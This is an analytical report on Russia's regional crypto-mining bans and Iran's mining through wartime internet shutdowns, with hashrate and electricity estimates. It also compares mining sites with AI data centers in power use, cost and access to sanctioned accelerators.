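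Officials and experts did not expect the bans to spread as far as they did. In October 2025 the deputy energy minister, Yevgeny Grabchak, said the ministry did not foresee any more that year, but by the end of the year the government was preparing the ban in Buryatia and Zabaykalsky. In January 2026 two specialists at Moscow's Higher School of Economics told TASS that new bans were unlikely in 2026. One of them, Sergei Sasim, argued that regions short of power rarely have low electricity prices, so miners have little reason to go there.

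Russia's energy ministry estimated that miners were drawing about 1 GW from Moscow's grid, according to CNews. In July, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree banning mining in Moscow and in eight districts and one town of the Kursk region, which borders Ukraine. The decree also bans taking part in mining pools, so miners cannot avoid it by claiming that they only supply hashrate to someone else.

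The energy ministry of Moscow Region, which surrounds the city, says the ban freed 500 MW. It plans to use this capacity for social infrastructure, according to the newspaper Podmoskovye Segodnya. The authorities intend to add 4.7 GW to the grid of Moscow and the region by 2032, when the ban ends. The ministry said it would be wrong to use this new capacity for mining when customers are paying for it through their tariffs. It ranks factories, housing and artificial intelligence above mining.

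Data centers in the capital region are expected to reach 3.6 GW by 2032, or 17% of peak demand, according to Realtid's *Kremls elräkning styr nu bitcoin*. Moscow does not intend to use less electricity for computing, so the mining ban leaves more of the available power for other computing.

### Why miners can still work in Bratsk

In the Irkutsk region, the ban covers 21 districts and eight cities in the south but not Bratsk in the north. The ban applies to the parts of the grid where the shortage is worst, according to SIA.ru.

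DL News reports that a spokesperson for Buryatia's energy ministry put the combined shortage in Irkutsk, Buryatia and Zabaykalsky at nearly 3,000 MW. Switching off a mine next to the Bratsk dam would help only if the lines to the southeast could carry the extra power. Irkutsk's governor, Igor Kobzev, wants new power stations and a direct-current line from central Siberia to the southeast, which suggests the existing lines can't carry enough. According to SIA's *В Иркутской области энергопотребление рухнуло на 5,9% из-за запрета майнинга*, the region will not consider lifting the ban until such projects are finished.

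The boundary also benefits En+, which can keep selling power from its dam to cryptocurrency mines there. But miners can operate freely in many Russian regions where En+ has no dams, so there is no need to assume that the company arranged the boundary.

Miners can also stay in Buryatia and Zabaykalsky if they do not use the national grid. According to Acsour, a registered miner needs official confirmation that the site is not connected to the grid. Kommersant reports that industrial miners are often switching to gas-fired generation, though it attributes this to grid prices and other market conditions.

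### Penalties in Russia

For most of the time since the bans began, miners have risked disconnection and claims for unpaid electricity more than punishment for mining itself. Theft of power is already a crime, and according to Podmoskovye Segodnya, an unauthorised connection can bring a fine of up to 300,000 rubles (about $3,600) or up to five years in prison. The power company can also sue for the cost of the electricity and take the equipment to cover the debt.

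Irkutskenergosbyt, which sells electricity to households in the Irkutsk region, has been suing miners since 2019 for using the household tariff. Its director, Andrei Kharitonov, told SIA.ru in April 2026 that it had filed 2,170 claims totaling almost 1.4 billion rubles. It had won 1,404 of them and recovered nearly 700 million rubles, or about $6,000 per case. Customers often say they used the electricity to charge an electric car or heat a greenhouse or chicken coop. One claimed to be drying timber for a new house, but the plot had only a dugout with a 150 kW connection, and the bill came to 900,000 rubles.

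A bill before Russia's parliament would make unregistered mining a crime when it earns more than 3.5 million rubles (about $42,000) or causes serious damage. The basic penalty would be a fine of up to 1.5 million rubles, compulsory work or up to two years of forced labour. An organised group could face five years in prison. Lawmakers were also considering administrative fines of up to 10 million rubles. Acsour describes prison as an existing penalty for illegal mining, but CNews reported in August 2026 that the new fines and confiscation rules were not yet final.

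### Did the bans reduce mining or move it?

The best evidence of a real reduction comes from the Irkutsk region. According to The Moscow Times, Kobzev said that the winter ban of 2025 freed 320 MW, and that building the same capacity in new power stations would have cost 146 billion rubles. That is more than $5 million per megawatt, which is high for a conventional plant, so the saving may be overstated. The 320 MW figure is more believable because, according to SIA, it refers to legal mining, which involves large sites with known grid connections.

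The region's total electricity use fell by 5.9% in 2025, to 67.6 terawatt-hours. That is a drop of about 4.2 terawatt-hours. If 320 MW of mining stayed off on every day that a ban applied, it would account for about 2.6 of them:

320 MW × 343 days × 24 hours ≈ 2.6 TWh

Officials attribute the rest to a mild winter. BitRiver may also have contributed, because its northern sites lost power in December 2024 in a dispute with En+. A 100 MW site that stayed off all year would account for another 0.9 terawatt-hours unrelated to the ban.

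Sergei Eresov, a deputy director of the Irkutsk grid company, said the power shortage was systemic and that the mining ban had not solved it. The company also lost about 800 million rubles in revenue. But technical failures on the region's power and heating networks fell by 30% in early January 2026, which may be partly due to the lower load.

Siberia as a whole shows a similar drop. Data centers there, which the grid operator counts as including crypto mines, used 3.6 terawatt-hours less over 12 months, an average drop of about 410 MW, according to Prime's *Энергопотребление дата-центров в Сибири упало на 3,6 миллиардов кВтч* (2026). But household use rose in 2026. Some miners may have moved their machines into homes, though electric heating could also explain the increase.

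According to Kharitonov, large legal miners in Irkutsk moved to the north of the region or to other parts of Russia, while small illegal ones stayed in the same districts. In 2025 many of the illegal miners moved their machines into garages, where the new limits on cheap household power did not apply. Some began to switch off when the limits were extended to garage cooperatives in January 2026. He had the impression that illegal mining had declined that year, although his company's map still showed almost 8,000 suspected sites. A higher electricity price seems to have affected the illegal miners more than the ban did.

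Nationally, computing capacity kept growing. On 30 September 2026 Russia had 5,380 MW of operating data centers and mines, including 1,055 MW connected since January, according to Prime's *Мощность ЦОДов и устройств для майнеров в России выросла на 24%* (2026). The grid operator does not report the two separately. Kommersant's *Мощность ЦОД и объектов майнинга в России выросла в 2026 году* (2026) gives an industry forecast that commercial data centers will grow from 991 MW to only about 1,100 MW in 2026, which would account for roughly a tenth of the new connections. The rest must be mines, or data centers that companies and the state run for their own use.

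Connected sites do not always run at full power, but their electricity use is also rising. The grid operator expects their share of national consumption to grow from 2.2% in 2025 to 2.6% in 2026, an increase of about 4 terawatt-hours. Siberia's use fell by almost as much, so sites elsewhere in the country must have added considerably more than Siberia lost.

Luxor's estimates show that Russia's hashrate fell slightly during 2026. The bans probably contributed little to the fall, because mining shrank faster in the rest of the world. In May, Russian mining companies blamed the bitcoin price, the strong ruble and expensive electricity for the lack of growth, according to Kommersant.

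The Moscow ban is too recent to judge from these estimates. If 500 MW of mining had disappeared, Russia's hashrate should have fallen by 20 to 25 EH/s, assuming machines that average 20 to 25 J/TH. Luxor's estimate fell by only 8 EH/s between the second and third quarters. The estimate may not yet reflect the ban, the miners may have restarted elsewhere, or the 500 MW may include connections that nobody was using. Realtid claims in its headline that Russia is switching off a sixth of the bitcoin network, but a sixth is the whole country's share. Even the full 1 GW in the capital's grid would be only 4% to 5% of the network.

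Counts of mining sites also suggest that miners are relocating. Rambler reports that the number of farms MTS detected rose by 44% in 2025, the first year of the bans, after rising by only 7% the year before. In August and September 2026 the number rose by 6% in Moscow Region, where officials were reporting 500 MW of freed capacity. Both reports could be correct if a few large legal mines closed while many small ones opened. CNews reports that the count also rose by 24% in Khanty-Mansiysk and 22% in Krasnoyarsk, although miners from Moscow alone could not explain increases that large and quick.

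Some machines did go out of use. The Industrial Mining Association told Kommersant that some miners had moved their equipment out of places such as Irkutsk and others had abandoned it, according to DL News. The association opposes the bans and may overstate their effects, but its account is plausible because miners have reason to abandon old machines that would earn too little to cover the cost of moving them.

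The bans cleared large legal mines out of some overloaded areas, as intended. Russia's computing capacity kept growing, however, and the bans had much less effect on people with a few machines in a garage. In October 2026, prosecutors in Irkutsk said the region was still attractive to miners.

### Who loses power first

Both governments put household electricity ahead of mining, but Russia has more ways to do so. It can send miners to places with spare power, and officials are looking for more such places. In October 2026 Russia's antimonopoly service proposed offering miners idle substations built for the oil industry in Khanty-Mansiysk, SIA.ru reports. Another proposal would charge large customers for the grid capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it. The mining industry opposes this because it would make switching off when prices are low much more expensive.

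Iran's power shortages are nationwide, so moving a mine to another province does little to avoid them. The government instead tells licensed mines to stop in summer and start again in autumn. Their owners lose four months of income a year, while unlicensed competitors keep running unless inspectors find them. During severe shortages, Iran also cuts power to steelworks and closes schools and government offices, so a computing site would need very strong political support or its own fuel supply to run without interruption.

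Russian officials already treat other kinds of computing better than mining. Moscow Region's ministry explicitly gives AI priority, and the grid operator forecasts that data centers and cryptocurrency mines will reach 15.3 GW within five years, Kommersant reported. In return, a decree signed by President Vladimir Putin requires private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity for the authorities to use when needed, according to Prime.

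## What war and internet shutdowns did to Iran's mining

A mine earns nothing if it loses either its electricity or its connection to the mining pool. When a government cuts off a country's internet at a known hour, the mines that depend on it stop together, and the worldwide hashrate should fall by the amount they were contributing. Miners can't hide that fall by using a proxy or operating without a licence, so outages offer a way to check the disputed estimates for Iran. The method worked reasonably well for Kazakhstan in 2022. Iran has had three such outages since June 2025, but its share of the network is too small for the outages to produce a clear estimate.

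### How big a fall has to be

TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) gives the formula for estimating the worldwide hashrate from block times:

hashrate = difficulty × 2³² ÷ average seconds between blocks

Between difficulty adjustments, the estimate changes only when blocks arrive faster or slower. Blocks arrive at random, following a Poisson process (*Entropy-Based Evidence for Bitcoin's Discrete Time Mechanism*, 2026), so a one-day reading is typically off by 8%.

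To detect an outage, one has to compare the block counts before and after it, and both are uncertain. If each period contains N blocks, the typical error of the comparison is √(2/N). For a fall to be twice that error, N has to be at least 8 divided by the square of the fall:

| Share of the network that stops | Days of blocks needed before and after |
|---|---|
| 12% (Kazakhstan, 2022) | 4 |
| 4.4% (Iran, if its mines use 1,400 MW at 30 J/TH) | 29 |
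| 2% | 139 |
| 0.8% (Iran, by Luxor's pre-war estimate) | 868 |

If Luxor is right about Iran's size, the outage would have to last more than two years, with no changes in mining anywhere else.

### Kazakhstan in January 2022

On 5 January 2022, during violent protests over fuel prices, Kazakhstan's main telecoms company shut off the internet nationwide. Tully reports that Larry Cermak of The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, found within a few hours that 12% of the world's hashrate had disappeared.

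Block times alone could not have shown this so quickly, because only about 24 blocks arrive in four hours and a hashrate estimate based on them has a typical error of 20%. Cermak also had figures showing that three pools (AntPool, Poolin and Binance Pool) had lost between 12% and 16% of their hashrate. A pool can measure its members' hashrate from the near-misses they keep sending, without waiting for blocks. The pool figures are therefore better evidence that many machines had stopped, but they are less useful for the worldwide total, because pools with few members in Kazakhstan would have lost much less.

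The economist Alex de Vries expected the fall to grow towards Cambridge's figure of 18%. It may not have, because the government had begun rationing miners' electricity in October.

Electricity data support the general size. The Cambridge figures imply a worldwide hashrate of about 188 EH/s that month, 12% of which is about 23 EH/s. At 40 to 60 J/TH, a reasonable range for the time, that needs 0.9 to 1.4 GW. The national grid operator had reported that demand in the first ten months of 2021 was 1,500 MW higher than a year earlier (Estecahandy, 2023, *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*). Other customers must have caused some of that growth, but it is compatible with the estimate for mining.

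### The June 2025 war and the Fordow rumour

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. According to the Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks shutdowns, Iran lost almost all internet access at 12:50 UTC on 18 June. Access came back partly on 21 June and fully on 25 June. On 22 June American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom. Users of the social network X then claimed that a 27.9% fall in the worldwide hashrate showed there had been secret bitcoin mines under Fordow.

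The electricity such mines would need makes the claim absurd. The network was running at about 900 EH/s, so 27.9% was about 250 EH/s. Even with machines as efficient as 20 J/TH:

250,000,000 TH/s × 20 J/TH = 5 GW

That is about seven times the power of the largest American mine, and all of it would turn into heat inside a mountain. It is also twice the 2,400 MW drop in national demand that Tavanir reported during the internet shutdown.

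The timing is also wrong. Mines that used Iran's ordinary internet should have stopped on 18 June, four days before the bombing. TheEnergyMag reported that the network's hashrate seemed to be recovering by 26 June, which could not have happened if the missing machines had been bombed.

A fall of 27.9% from one day to the next should happen by chance about once a year. A gap that large between the highest and lowest readings of a fortnight should be more common. But some of the June fall was real. The seven-day average dropped 15%, from nearly 950 EH/s to about 810, and weekly figures usually vary by only 3% by chance. TheEnergyMag found the steepest drop at Foundry USA, an American pool that has to comply with sanctions and is unlikely to serve many Iranians. The usual summer cutbacks by American miners probably explain most of the fall.

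Ordinary Iranian mines may have contributed to the drop, since the recovery coincided with the return of Iran's internet. If so, they soon restarted. Luxor estimated Iran's hashrate at 7 EH/s in mid-2025 and 9 EH/s in January 2026, so its estimates show no lasting decline from the war.

Closed workplaces must account for some of the 2,400 MW reduction Tavanir reported. Blackouts eased during the war for the same reason and returned within days of its end, according to Iran International's *Blackouts return to Iran as post-war strain exposes grid failures* (2025). The near-total internet shutdown also ran from a Wednesday afternoon to a Saturday morning, which covers the Iranian weekend. Marin Consult quotes Tavanir's deputy director, Mohammad Allahdad, as describing a reduction "on the days when the internet was down". Minute-by-minute load data would be a better test. Offices do not all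 close at 12:50 UTC, so a sudden drop in load at that time would be a good measure of the mines that lost their connection.

### The protest shutdown of January 2026

Iran's government cut the internet again at about 8 p.m. on 8 January 2026, during anti-government protests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, recorded almost no traffic from the country until 21 January and no sustained recovery until 27 January.

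An article on Gooya News, a Persian-language site run from abroad, claimed that 1,300 MW of demand disappeared from the grid when the internet was shut down and that the worldwide hashrate fell by 10%. It called this undeniable proof that the Revolutionary Guards and other state bodies run the world's largest bitcoin mines.

A loss of 1,300 MW is too small to explain a 10% fall in the network's hashrate. Ten percent was about 107 EH/s, and producing that with 1,300 MW would take machines that average 12 J/TH. Philpot puts modern hardware at 14 to 17 J/TH, and many of Iran's machines are far older. At 50 J/TH, 1,300 MW would account for 26 EH/s, or 2.4% of the network. The rest of the fall must have been due to chance or to miners elsewhere.

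The demand figure has the same weakness as Tavanir's. The first full day without internet was Friday 9 January, when Iranian offices close anyway, and protests can also close businesses. Even a perfect measurement of the machines that stopped would not show who owned them.

American weather can affect Bitcoin's hashrate reading much more than anything in Iran can. Early in 2026, a winter storm made large Texas miners switch off, and the reading fell from 1,133 to 690 EH/s within a couple of days, according to CryptoPotato's *U.S. Strikes on Iran Spark Debate Over Bitcoin Hashrate and Market Stability* (2026). That 39% fall was about 50 times Luxor's estimate of Iran's entire share.

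### The collapse after February 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The day before, the analyst Shanaka Anslem Perera had predicted on X that an air campaign of seven to ten days would cut Iran's electricity generation by 30% to 50% and its bitcoin mining to zero. Luxor's estimate of Iran's mining did fall by 78%, from about 9 to 2 EH/s, and stayed there in the next quarterly update.

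Luxor compared snapshots from January and spring, so its figures can't show which week the mines stopped. Some of the loss could date from the January shutdown. The rest has at least three possible explanations.

#### Damage to the grid

Philpot says strikes on energy infrastructure were to blame, because they made the grid unstable and forced emergency power rationing. Fortune (2026) reported that parts of Tehran lost power after missile strikes on 29 March. But on 8 April the energy minister, Abbas Aliabadi, said the grid was stable and had surplus generating capacity, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's power grid stable but energy minister warns of summer pressure* (2026). Aliabadi had good reason to sound reassuring in wartime, but a surplus is still believable because spring is mild and the war had shut down part of the economy.

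Short blackouts would not explain a fall this large. Jakub Zurawinski of Ari10, a cryptocurrency payments company, told Al Jouaid, writing for WIRED, that mining machines "just stop" when power is intermittent. The machines start again when power returns, so a mine that loses power for two hours a day loses about 8% of its output. To lose 78%, it would have to be off for nearly 19 hours a day. Rationing could have caused that if the authorities cut power to mines first, but they can only do so at sites they know about.

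#### Low bitcoin prices

Low mining income is a weak explanation for Iran's decline. Income had dropped to a record low by February, and Philpot considers this the main reason the worldwide hashrate fell. But the worldwide hashrate fell by only 5.8% between the same two snapshots, and neighbouring Oman and the United Arab Emirates held steady at about 30 EH/s each.

Iranian miners should also be among the last to switch off. Al Jouaid gives the price of industrial electricity as half a cent per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price at which even an old Antminer S9 would break even at the record-low hashprice. Licensed miners on the much higher export-linked tariff could have been losing money, but they are a minority.

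#### The internet shutdown

Philpot's explanation leaves out the internet shutdown. The government cut access on the first day of the strikes and did not restore it until 26 May. At 88 days, the shutdown was the longest national one on record, according to New Lines Magazine.

The best evidence for the internet shutdown's effect on mining comes from the city of Shiraz. Ahmadreza Khosravi, the head of the local power distribution company, said that many unlicensed mines had stopped because they had no internet, according to ILNA. Over 40 days of war, the company also found 67 machines at seven sites that had kept running on satellite links.

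The shutdown is probably the main cause of the spring fall, because it affected the whole country for three months while the reported blackouts were local. It seems to explain less about why Luxor's estimate stayed low after the internet came back, although Luxor took its third-quarter snapshot in June, only weeks after service resumed. Licensed sites would also have been closed for the summer by then, though the 7 EH/s of mid-2025 suggests that the season makes only a modest difference. A figure from October or later would be a much better test of whether the machines restarted.

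Iranian officials were soon describing mining as though nothing had changed. In July, Hadi Sefidmou of Tavanir said unlicensed miners were using more than 2,000 MW, according to Kayhan. Machines drawing that much power to produce the 2 EH/s that Luxor estimated would have to average 1,000 J/TH, ten times the energy an S9 uses per terahash. Sefidmou's figure is close to the one Tavanir gave a year earlier, so it may be an old estimate. Luxor's estimate could also be too low, because a pool may record a machine on a satellite link as being in another country. Sefidmou also said that inspectors had found more than 9,000 machines since March, so many machines were evidently still in the country, whether or not they were running.

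### Did closing the mines free 1,000 MW for cities?

The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported, without giving a source, that electricity suddenly returned to Iran's cities during the war because the government had closed its cryptocurrency mines, which freed 1,000 MW.

The article's other numbers seem unreliable. It says 700,000 machines drew about 1,000 MW, while Al Jouaid gives 2,000 MW for the same number. It also puts the average worldwide cost of producing a bitcoin at about 4 billion lira, which is roughly a thousand times too high.

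The 1,000 MW figure is probably too high, but not wildly so. If Iran had 10 to 20 EH/s before the war and lost 78% of it, the drop would have freed 390 to 780 MW, assuming the machines averaged 50 J/TH. Luxor's lower estimate gives 350 MW.

The claim that this ended the blackouts is harder to accept. Closed workplaces had also eased the shortage in June 2025, and they could easily have saved more electricity than the idle mines did. If the energy minister was right about surplus capacity in April, the cities didn't need the electricity the miners had been using, although the power stations would have saved fuel. There is also no good evidence that the government closed the mines deliberately. Khosravi's account suggests that many mines in Shiraz stopped as a side effect of the internet shutdown.

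### Which is harder to replace, power or internet?

Losing power can stop a whole mining region at once. In April 2021 flooding hit a coal mine that fuelled the power supply of cryptocurrency miners in Xinjiang, in western China, and the worldwide hashrate fell by a third overnight, according to Tully. But a power failure often affects only some areas. On 25 January 2022 southern Kazakhstan lost electricity for about twelve hours, while most of the country's biggest crypto mines were in the north. Other Kazakh miners, in the west, generated their own power at gas fields and, Estecahandy notes, were not connected to the public grid, so a blackout would not have stopped them. The nationwide internet shutdown three weeks earlier could have stopped all of these crypto mines.

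A mine needs so little data that its internet connection is much easier to replace than its power supply. The 67 machines in Shiraz show that a satellite terminal is enough. That is a tiny number of machines for a large city, though inspectors may have missed others. Miners who lost three months of income now have a reason to buy a terminal. In September 2026 Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to respond to a crisis by cutting the country's electricity instead of its internet (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*).

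Some people in Iran stayed connected. *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that bitcoin transactions there rose from about 20% of their usual level at the start of the 2026 wartime shutdown to more than 75% by its end, although internet traffic stayed below 1% of earlier levels for most of that time. These figures cover transactions, not mining, and a few well-connected users could account for much of the activity. But a mine with official protection could have used the same connections, and the authorities could have spared it from power rationing. Such a mine would have kept running through all three shutdowns without lowering the worldwide hashrate, so outages can't be used to count the mines that Iran's government most wants to keep.

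## What mining sites show about AI data centers

A cryptocurrency mine that closes leaves behind land, a substation and permission to draw power from the grid. AI data centers need all three, and their developers often wait years to get them. The data centers also need AI accelerators, which mining machines can't replace.

### What an AI operator could reuse

| Part of a mining site | Value to an AI data center |
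|---|---|
| Land, grid connection, transformers | Mostly reusable |
| Building | Partly reusable, after refitting |
| Cooling | Partly reusable for small sites, mostly replaced at large ones |
| Internet connection | Possibly enough for training, too weak for serving many users |
| Mining machines | None |

The grid connection is the most valuable part of a mining site. BitRiver could not use its new 100 MW building in Buryatia because it had no grid connection. Philpot describes mining companies in the United States that keep their power and land and replace only the computers.

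A mining building would need more work before it could house AI servers. Mining machines can run in a shipping container cooled by fans that blow in outside air. AI servers are much more expensive, more sensitive to dust, and produce more heat per rack. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an AI site of about 10 MW normally has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, while a 1 MW site can use the air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets. Siberia's cold air would lower the cost of cooling, but a hangar cooled by fans would still need a new cooling plant.

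A mine sends and receives very little data. While a model is training, its accelerators exchange enormous amounts of data, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that this traffic stays inside the building. The outside connection carries only occasional large transfers, such as training data. A remote mine could therefore become a training site without a major new fiber line, although it would need an expensive internal network. Serving millions of users, however, would require a fast and reliable outside connection.

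The largest difference between mining sites and AI data centers is the cost of the computers. *Google Omaha*, an entry in research group Epoch AI's database of AI data centers, puts the capital cost of a Google site in Nebraska at $9.0 billion for 237 MW of computing equipment, or about $38 million per megawatt. A megawatt of mining machines, at 3.25 kW and $3,000 each, costs about $0.9 million. A company that can afford to fill a site with mining machines may therefore have far too little money to fill it with accelerators.

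### What happens when the power stops

Unlike a mine, an AI data center can lose work in progress when the power fails, because thousands of accelerators train a large model in one long calculation. Operators regularly save the state of the model, and after a sudden power cut they have to resume from the last saved copy. If they save once an hour, a cut destroys half an hour of work on average, and restarting takes more time.

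Even a planned stop is expensive for an AI data center. If Google's $38 million per megawatt were spread over four years, each hour would cost about $1,080 per megawatt, whether or not the machines were running. A megawatt of mining machines at 20 J/TH earns about $54 an hour at the hashprice of late November 2026, before paying for electricity. Part of the Google figure is for buildings that last longer than four years, so the actual hourly cost would be lower, but still far more than the mining machines earn.

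Ethan Vera of Luxor told Philpot that miners can power down in an instant, "something the AI capacity replacing them can't yet do." Luxor sells services to miners, so Vera has an interest in making them sound useful to the grid. With enough warning, an AI operator can save its work and pause, but the cost of idle hardware gives AI companies a strong reason not to.

A yearly four-month shutdown like the one Iran imposes on licensed mines would be ruinous for an AI data center. An AI site would need an exemption, its own power station, or backup generators large enough to run it through long shortages, none of which a mine needs.

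An internet shutdown would do less harm to AI training than to mining, because a training site that already had its data could keep working. Such a site could have kept training throughout Iran's 88-day shutdown in 2026.

### How many accelerators a mine's power could run

The usual unit for comparing AI sites is the H100, an accelerator that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each one uses 700 watts, and the rest of the server adds nearly as much. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. Some power for cooling brings this to about 1.4 kW:

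175,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = 125,000 H100s

32 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 23 H100s

The first figure uses the planned size of Iran's Rafsanjan farm, and the second uses the average unlicensed site in Tehran province.

Newer chips do more computation with the same power, and Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. H100s became widely available in 2023, so three years of progress at that rate would make a 2026 chip about 4.1 times as efficient as an H100. A site would hold fewer of the newer chips, because each one draws more power, but it could do the work of many more H100s than it could power.

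| Site or group of sites | Power | H100s it could run | With 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average unlicensed site, Tehran province | 32 kW | 23 | 94 |
| Iranian industrial park raided by inspectors | about 5 MW | 3,600 | 15,000 |
| Rafsanjan, documented use | 60 MW | 43,000 | 180,000 |
| BitRiver at Bratsk | 100 MW | 71,000 | 290,000 |
| Rafsanjan, planned size | 175 MW | 125,000 | 510,000 |
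| All mining in Russia | 3.2 to 4.1 GW | 2.3 to 2.9 million | 9 to 12 million |

The last column depends on the assumed rate of progress, which can be roughly checked against Epoch AI's figures for the Nebraska site. The site now has computing power equal to 199,000 H100s and uses 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent, because many of its chips are older. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. The computing power added by then would use 0.22 kW per H100-equivalent. The table assumes 0.34 kW for a 2026 chip, which is reasonable for a chip newer than most of Google's current ones and older than those it will add by 2028.

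Leading AI clusters are larger than any documented mine in Iran. Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, has 150,000 H100s and 50,000 similar H200s, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. At 1.4 kW each, these chips need about 280 MW. The 60 MW documented at the Rafsanjan mine would run about a fifth as many chips of the same generation. With 2026 chips, the mine would come close to matching Colossus 1's computing power, but newer American sites are also growing. Epoch AI estimates that building one of them, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, has already cost $18 billion, TechSpot reports.

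Matching Colossus 1 would take more than 2,100 average-sized hidden mines in Tehran, all filled with 2026 chips. Those sites would still lack the fast connections that let Colossus 1's accelerators work together.

Russia already has enough electricity for a great deal of AI computing. Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* describes an earlier Russian plan for up to ten supercomputers by 2030, each with 10,000 to 15,000 H100s. All ten would need 140 to 210 MW, less than half of the 533 MW that the mining company BitRiver alone managed in 2024.

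### Why accelerators are harder to obtain than mining machines

Chinese companies make nearly all the world's mining machines, and China lets them sell to Russia. But the best AI accelerators come from American designers, whose products need an export licence. Even a country that designed its own accelerators would struggle to manufacture them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the packaging of advanced AI chips, that only three companies make the fast memory these chips use, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

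TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, so mining chips probably depend on some of the same factories as AI chips. But governments restrict the sale of AI chips to Russia and have done little to stop the trade in mining machines.

AI chips have reached China on a large scale despite these restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone document nearly 300,000, so the evidence for large-scale smuggling does not come only from a statistical model. Russia, by contrast, mainly receives ordinary chips of the kind found in cruise missiles, according to Fortune (2026).

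#### What Russia has bought

Alexander Bakulin, commercial director of the Russian server maker Yadro, estimated that Russian customers spent 60 billion rubles on AI servers in 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Рынок серверов для ИИ в России достиг 60 млрд рублей* (2026). Yadro sells AI servers and may want the market to look large. Its competitor Fplus estimated 30 to 40 billion, according to CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026). Both figures include servers assembled in Russia, which also use foreign accelerators.

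Neither company said how many accelerators it bought. The price of an Nvidia server in Russia reached a million dollars in October 2026, according to *Серверы с NVIDIA для российского ИИ подорожали до миллиона долларов* (Antipov, 2026). A typical server of this kind holds eight accelerators. If the average price in 2025 was between $400,000 and $1 million, then 30 to 60 billion rubles ($360 million to $720 million) would have bought roughly 2,900 to 14,500 accelerators. They would draw 4 to 20 MW, less than 1% of what Russian miners use. If the companies bought cheaper servers with weaker chips, they would have more accelerators but not necessarily more computing power.

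Supply seems to have tightened considerably since. Imports of servers with AI accelerators under the parallel import scheme fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and delivery times rose from two months to six, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026). The figures come from a company called Kodik and appeared in a vendor's press release, so they are weaker evidence than customs data. They also exclude servers that arrive in other ways. Antipov attributes the high prices to a worldwide shortage as well as to foreign restrictions, and the shortage would have hurt Russian buyers even without sanctions.

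Some of the best chips still get past sanctions. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers presented a server that can hold up to 20 Nvidia H200s, which are banned from export to Russia, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. This does not prove that the company has many H200s.

There is better evidence for MSU-270, a supercomputer at Moscow State University. The Insider's *Moscow State University’s new supercomputer, controlled by Putin’s daughter* reports that the news outlet T-invariant found it contains Nvidia equipment, bought through a Chinese intermediary, and cost at least $37.4 million. At the server prices assumed above, that would buy 300 to 750 accelerators, which need about 1 MW at most, so this prestigious national project would be a small site by the standards of Russian mining.

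Russia is unlikely to replace these imports with its own chips soon. Its industrial plan aims to master 28-nanometre production, a 2011 technology, by 2030, while leading AI chips are made at 3 nanometres. CNews reported that in October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI hardware in the systems that run critical infrastructure, because no Russian equivalent existed.

China is the more likely source of AI chips. In May 2026 German Gref, the head of Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, said he hoped to run its GigaChat model on Chinese chips, according to Reuters (2026). Sberbank has to compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which are also ordering Huawei's Ascend 950, a chip that Reuters says trails Nvidia's H200. Sberbank currently uses stockpiled Western accelerators, Chinese alternatives and uncompetitive Russian chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Another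 bank, VTB, began introducing Chinese accelerators in March and said they performed well without major changes.

Russia could therefore come to depend on China for AI hardware, as it does for mining machines. For now, Chinese companies want more accelerators than they can get, and Russian buyers have to wait behind much larger customers. That could change if Huawei's output grows faster than Chinese demand.

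#### What Iran has bought

Iran's purchases seem much smaller. In early 2025 officials promised three sites with AI accelerators by June, in Tehran, on Kish Island and elsewhere, according to ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI*. In April Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, told parliament that Iran had "a very good calculation infrastructure" and that 12 universities and nearly 20 companies had joined a national AI platform, according to *Iran making heavy investment in buying GPUs*. Afshin later said that the equipment for a national site had arrived but the opening would be delayed until late September, according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. None of these statements gives the number of accelerators.

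Iran's budget suggests it can't have many AI accelerators. Officials spoke of investing $20 billion in AI but earmarked only $115 million, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). Google's site cost about $45,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings. At that rate, $115 million would pay for about 2,500. The National reports that Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for accelerators, which would reduce the number to about 850 if everything else also cost three times as much. Even 2,500 H100s would need only 3.5 MW. But the Revolutionary Guards may have a separate budget, and would have no reason to publish it.

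Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told The National that Iran can smuggle small batches of older chips but lacks the stable electricity, modern grid and cooling equipment that large data centers need. Iran has run mines of tens of megawatts on that grid, so his point about electricity holds more for reliability than for quantity. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* also concludes that sanctions and isolation have severely limited Iran's AI ambitions.

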